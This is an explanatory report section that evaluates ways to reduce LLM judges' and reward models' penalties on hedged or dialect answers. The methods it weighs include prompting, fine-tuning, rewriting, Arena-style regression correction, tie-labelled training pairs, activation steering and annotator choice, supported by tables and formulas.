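Kharchenko and colleagues tried three remedies on their interview judges. The simplest was an instruction that equally strong answers should get the same rating whether or not they contain hedges. They then added three example pairs that should get equal ratings and asked the model to talk through its thinking. Finally, they fine-tuned the models, which means training them further, on pairs of hedged and confident answers. The table shows how many points lower the hedged answers scored on the five-point scale:

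| Model | No remedy | Instruction | Instruction, examples and reasoning | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.30 | 1.12 | 0.96 | not tested |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.25 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.16 | 0.62 |
| Command R+ | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.55 | not tested |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.05 |
| Phi-4 | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.03 |

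The instruction reduced the average penalty by 11% and the longer prompt reduced it by 23%, but each increased the penalty in two models. Nearly half of the longer prompt's improvement came from OLMoE. With only 20 interviews per style, some of the smaller changes could easily be due to chance. The original prompt already asked for an explanation before the rating, so the longer prompt's effect may come more from the examples than from the reasoning.

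*Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) told judges, "Do NOT penalize for informal language or non-standard English." Every grading prompt included this instruction, so the experiment can't show how much it helps.

For Llama 3.3 70B, switching to another model would reduce the penalty more than either prompt did, because every other model had a smaller penalty even without a remedy. But a judge that ignores one feature of style may react strongly to another. In *Judging the Judges*, GPT-4o had only a slight preference for markdown formatting, while the other four judges had strong preferences. In EMBER, GPT-4o was one of the judges that rejected many correct answers because they contained a weakener.

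Fine-tuning reduced the average penalty in five models from 0.55 to 0.23, or 59%, and nearly eliminated it in two of them. The paper's figure of a 66% average reduction is too high because it compares these five models with a baseline that includes all seven. One of the models left out of the fine-tuning was Llama 3.3 70B, which had by far the largest penalty but which the researchers lacked the resources to train.

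A bigger concern is what the training rewarded. It minimised this loss:

$$0.5\,(s_h-s_c)^2 + 0.5\,D_{\text{KL}}(P_h\,\|\,P_c) + 0.2\,M(h_h,h_c) + 0.01\,(s_h^2+s_c^2)$$

Here $s_h$ and $s_c$ are the expected ratings of the hedged and confident answers. $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how much the probabilities of the five marks differ between the two answers, and $M$ measures how much the model's internal states differ. The last term penalises high ratings of either answer.

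The loss formula does not reward a model for distinguishing good answers from bad ones. A model that gave every answer a 1, with the same internal state each time, would achieve the lowest possible loss. The fine-tuned models may still distinguish good answers from bad ones, but Kharchenko and colleagues do not report checking this. An employer would need to confirm that answers still score much lower when their main point is removed.

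### Scoring content and communication separately

The interview prompt asks for one rating that covers clarity, relevance and depth, so an employer can't see which of these lowered a hedged answer's rating. Separate marks for content and communication would show where the answer lost points, and the employer could weight them to suit the job. Suppose hedging lowers the communication mark by one point and doesn't affect the content mark. If communication counts for 10% of a database engineer's total and 40% of an emergency dispatcher's, the engineer loses 0.1 points and the dispatcher loses 0.4.

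This works only if style doesn't affect the content mark. Llama 3.3 70B rated candidates who hedged lower on technical understanding, so adding a criterion called "technical knowledge" probably wouldn't be enough. A list of specific points leaves less room for a general impression to affect the mark. For the slow web page, the judge could check whether the candidate identifies the missing index, proposes adding one and plans to time the page again. It should probably do this in a separate request, so that remarks about communication can't influence the content mark.

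Some penalty may remain even then, since GPT-4o rejected those correct answers in EMBER despite having a reference answer. It is also hard to write a checklist for "What is your greatest strength?" Kharchenko and colleagues didn't test separate marks, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

### Rewriting every answer into one style

A developer could instead have a language model rewrite all the answers in the same plain style before passing them to the judge. Priest tested this on 500 of the financial complaints, each written in 36 styles. GPT-4o-mini rewrote all 18,000 texts to be plain, neutral, polite and chronological, with instructions to keep every fact and the writer's degree of certainty.

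The complaint systems chose between no action (0), a remedy without money (1) and money (2). Before the rewriting, GPT-4o-mini's decisions averaged 0.031 higher for a college-educated style than for a high-school one, and 0.024 higher for a high-status style than for a low-status one. After the rewriting, these gaps were 0.002 and 0.003. The decisions responded to changes in the facts about as strongly as before.

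The same rewriting reversed two of the gaps in Jev, the system that gives probabilities. Jev had slightly favoured older and college-educated styles, and afterwards it favoured younger and high-school styles by nearly as much. Some traces of the original style survived, especially in vocabulary. Rewriting each complaint in three standard styles and averaging the results brought Jev's gaps close to zero, but this method requires three rewrites and three decisions per complaint.

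Rewriting also didn't make decisions noticeably more consistent between versions of the same complaint, probably because a rewrite is one more paraphrase. It may work less well for real writers than it did here, because GPT-4o-mini had produced the styled versions, and a model may be better at undoing its own imitation of a style than at standardising a person's writing.

Hedges are especially hard for a rewriter to handle. A rewriter that preserves certainty, as Priest's did, keeps the "I think" in "I think the query has no index", so the judge can still penalise it. Deleting the phrase makes an engineer who was only 70% sure appear certain. The rewriter can't tell from the sentence alone whether a hedge expresses politeness or doubt, and hedges in statements of fact do help to predict mistakes.

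For dialect speakers, the main risk is mistranslation. A rewriter might turn "I be checking the logs", which describes a habit, into "I am checking the logs", which describes what the speaker is doing now. Speakers of Standard American English face less of this risk because their answers need less rewriting.

In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English*, Gemini 3 Flash translated 17,479 tweets into Standard American English, and a sentiment classifier gave the original and the translation different labels in 18.6% of cases. In those cases, the translation got the more positive label about twice as often as the original. The classifier may have misread the dialect, or the translations may have softened the tweets. Translation also erases the dialect and leaves the model's bias against it in place, according to the paper.

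Even the "standard" style depends on which model does the rewriting. In *Voice Under Revision* (2026), three models moved personal stories towards the same polished prose, even when prompted to preserve the writer's voice. But GPT-5.4 and Gemini merged sentences into longer ones, while Claude split them into shorter ones. If a judge prefers short sentences, the choice of rewriter could change everyone's score.

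Rewriting also won't help when the judge scores an answer wrongly because its reasoning is unfamiliar. *RealMath-Eval* took 72 student maths answers whose scores from a judge were wrong by at least two points, and standardised their presentation while keeping the logic. After the rewrite, 64 of the scores were still wrong by at least two points.

A judge can't fairly grade an applicant's communication from a rewritten answer, because it would be grading the rewriter's communication instead. An employer who cares about communication would have to score the original as well.

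### Subtracting the effect of style from the score

Chatbot leaderboards use a statistical correction that leaves the text alone. On Chatbot Arena, people compare answers from two unnamed chatbots and vote for the better one, and a Bradley–Terry model converts the votes into a strength for each chatbot. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added the differences in style between the two answers:

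$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_A-\beta_B+\gamma_1 z_1+\dots+\gamma_k z_k)}}$$

The $\beta$s are the chatbots' strengths. Each $z$ is the difference between two answers in one style feature, such as length or the number of headings, and its $\gamma$ is the estimated effect of that feature on votes. For length, $z$ is the difference between the two answers' lengths divided by their sum. A difference of 20 tokens (fragments of text) therefore gives a $z$ of 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40. Ranking chatbots by $\beta$ alone removes the estimated effect of style.

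Length had the largest effect of the features tested. After the correction, GPT-4o-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. Arena's *Sentiment Control* later added emoji and tone, and used a language model to label the tone of each response. A similar approach could count or label hedges in interview answers.

The method fails when style and quality go together. Li and colleagues give the example of a step-by-step explanation, which makes an answer both longer and better. The regression then attributes some of the improvement to length, so the answer gets too little credit for its quality.

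The same thing would happen with hedging in interviews. Suppose the score depends on the quality of the answer, $q$, and the amount of hedging, $h$:

$$s = \theta q + \gamma h + \text{noise}$$

If the employer has no separate measure of $q$ and regresses scores on hedging alone, the estimated effect of hedging is, on average:

$$\hat\gamma = \gamma + \theta\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(q,h)}{\mathrm{Var}(h)}$$

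Suppose all variables are measured in standard deviations and $\theta = 1$. If the judge has no bias ($\gamma = 0$) but candidates who know less hedge more, with a correlation of −0.3 between knowledge and hedging, the estimate of $\gamma$ will be −0.3. Correcting for it will give extra points to candidates who tend to know less. If candidates who know more hedge more instead, with a correlation of +0.3, a real penalty of −0.3 will produce an estimate of zero, and the employer won't correct it.

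Estimating $\gamma$ from matched pairs solves this, because the two versions of an answer have the same quality. Comparing each candidate's answers only with that candidate's other answers removes stable differences between people, but it isn't enough, because the same person probably hedges more on the questions they know least about. An auditor who found that each additional hedge per 100 words lowers a score by 0.04 points could add those points back. The correction would still return points to everyone who hedged, including people who were expressing real doubt. It would also be wrong for individual answers if the penalty per hedge varied between answers.

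### Teaching a reward model when to prefer confidence

For reward models, the most direct remedy is to change the training data. Leng and colleagues took pairs of responses in which annotators had clearly preferred one, and added a high or low confidence score to each. They then trained existing reward models further, using a loss that is smallest when

$$r(\text{chosen, high}) > r(\text{chosen, low}) \quad\text{and}\quad r(\text{rejected, low}) > r(\text{rejected, high})$$

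The reward model learns to reward confidence in good responses and doubt in bad ones. Using it to train a Llama 3 chatbot reduced the gap between the chatbot's stated confidence and its accuracy on school maths problems by 6.44 percentage points compared with ordinary training. The chatbot's accuracy on these problems rose by 2.73 points.

Their other method leaves the reward model alone and adjusts the reward while the chatbot trains:

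$$r = \hat r + 2\,(\hat r - \bar r)(c - 0.5)$$

Here $\hat r$ is the reward for the response without its confidence score, $\bar r$ is a running average of recent rewards, and $c$ is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. A chatbot that states 90% confidence gains 0.8 points if its response scores one point above the running average and loses 0.8 if the response scores one point below.

Both methods work on confidence scores that the chatbot adds when asked, so their effect on phrases like "I think" is uncertain. They are also a poor fit for scoring people. The first method trains the model to prefer the confident version of a good response, so someone who knows the answer but hedges out of politeness would still lose points.

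### Adding pairs that teach a model to ignore style

To make a reward model insensitive to a style, developers can add matched pairs and label them as ties. If a tie counts as half a win for each response, the Bradley–Terry loss for the pair is:

$$-\tfrac12\log P(a \text{ preferred to } b)-\tfrac12\log P(b \text{ preferred to } a)$$

The loss for a tie label is smallest, at 0.69, when the two scores are equal, and it rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2 points. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) uses tie labels slightly differently. It pairs two answers with an unrelated question, so neither should win, regardless of formatting.

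*RewardExplainer* instead adds the favoured feature to the answer that people rejected and trains the reward model to still prefer the answer they chose. To reduce a penalty on hedging, a developer could make wrong answers sound more assertive. Too many such pairs might teach the model that assertive answers are bad, so it would be sensible to include correct assertive answers too. The developer should also check for vagueness, which preference models already reward too much, according to *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025).

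Developers can also give the existing training pairs different weights. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, estimated how each pair affected a reward model's preference for long, heavily formatted answers, then retrained the model with new weights. It had to pick the correct answer from pairs like these:

| Test pairs | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| The correct answer is longer or more formatted | 87.6% | 73.6% |
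| Both answers have the same style | 70.6% | 69.1% |
| The correct answer is shorter or less formatted | 42.4% | 56.6% |

The retrained model gained 14.2 points where style was misleading and lost 14.0 where it was helpful. That loss isn't necessarily harmful, because the original model got some of those answers right for the wrong reason. But if longer answers are better in most of the cases a developer cares about, the retrained model will make more mistakes overall. A reward model that stopped reacting to hedges might have the same problem, since chatbots' hedged answers tend to be wrong more often.

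*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* reports that earlier methods consistently involved this trade-off and that its own method avoids it by adjusting the model as it scores. A change aimed at style can also damage something that seems unrelated. The new weights in *Patterning in Practice* made accuracy collapse on some safety questions, which the researchers traced to a small group of training pairs.

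### Changing a model's internal state

Fein and colleagues reduced a reward model's penalty for hedging without retraining the model. They averaged the model's internal state over hedged answers and over plain answers, and took the difference between the two averages as a direction that represents hedging. Before the model scores an answer, their method subtracts the part of the model's internal state that lies along that direction.

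Afterwards, all five models were more accurate when the correct answer contained a hedge. They still scored the plain version higher when they had ranked the answers correctly, but now scored the hedged version higher when they had ranked them wrongly. Average accuracy on a general benchmark stayed at 70.1%. This is the best evidence so far that a reward model can lose much of its penalty for hedging and remain useful.

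The strength of the correction matters. In a similar experiment with stated confidence levels, a full-strength correction raised the correlation between the confidence level a model preferred and whether it was right from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B. At one and a half times that strength, the correlation was close to zero for both. Developers have already overcorrected for length in several newer reward models, which were trained on data meant to stop them favouring long answers and now penalise long correct answers instead.

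*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* used a related method, activation steering, to make language models more likely to continue dialect text in dialect. Steering increased this tendency about twice as much as the best alternative, among methods that included prompting and fine-tuning. It also made the models' sentiment labels agree more often across dialects, with agreement rising from 74% to 87% for Phi-4. However, the strongest settings made Phi-4 noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. The study didn't test whether steering changes the scores a judge gives speakers.

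These methods need access to the model's internal state, so an employer can't use them on a commercial model that only returns text.

### Annotators who speak the variety

Hiring annotators who speak a dialect could prevent one source of bias, because they are less likely to misunderstand a good answer and reject it. They can also catch bad examples. In *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025), native speakers of African American English ranked two programs' conversions of 100 sentences, and their agreement, corrected for chance, was a fairly good 0.61.

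But annotators who understand a dialect may still be biased against it. The French Canadian students in the first matched-guise study shared the preference for English, and a reward model would learn a prejudice like that from its annotators. Developers could check for this by asking annotators to compare matched pairs in the two dialects and seeing whether they choose each dialect equally often. Even that check wouldn't show whether a reward model trained on their choices treats speakers more fairly, and these studies didn't test that.

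### Asking speakers to change

An employer's cheapest remedy is to tell candidates to sound more direct. Leaving out hedges might raise some candidates' scores, though sounding more confident can make a worse impression on human listeners.

Van Koevering and Field oppose asking chatbot users to "write more directly", arguing that hedging is mostly unconscious and that the request burdens users unfairly. Users could have a language model rephrase their requests first, but then people who hedge would pay for extra tokens, which Van Koevering and Field describe as a price on language features associated with women. They are also wary of systems that automatically standardise what people write, because some people want to keep their own style. They would rather train models to take a document's readers into account, so that the user's phrasing influences the document less.

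People have some control over their hedging, but it seems hard to change, since Supreme Court advocates hedged almost as often in their rehearsed openings as elsewhere. If professional speakers don't remove their hedges after weeks of preparation, a nervous candidate in a recorded interview probably won't either. Second-language speakers would have to watch for hedges while also searching for words, and dialect speakers would have to change their grammar as well.
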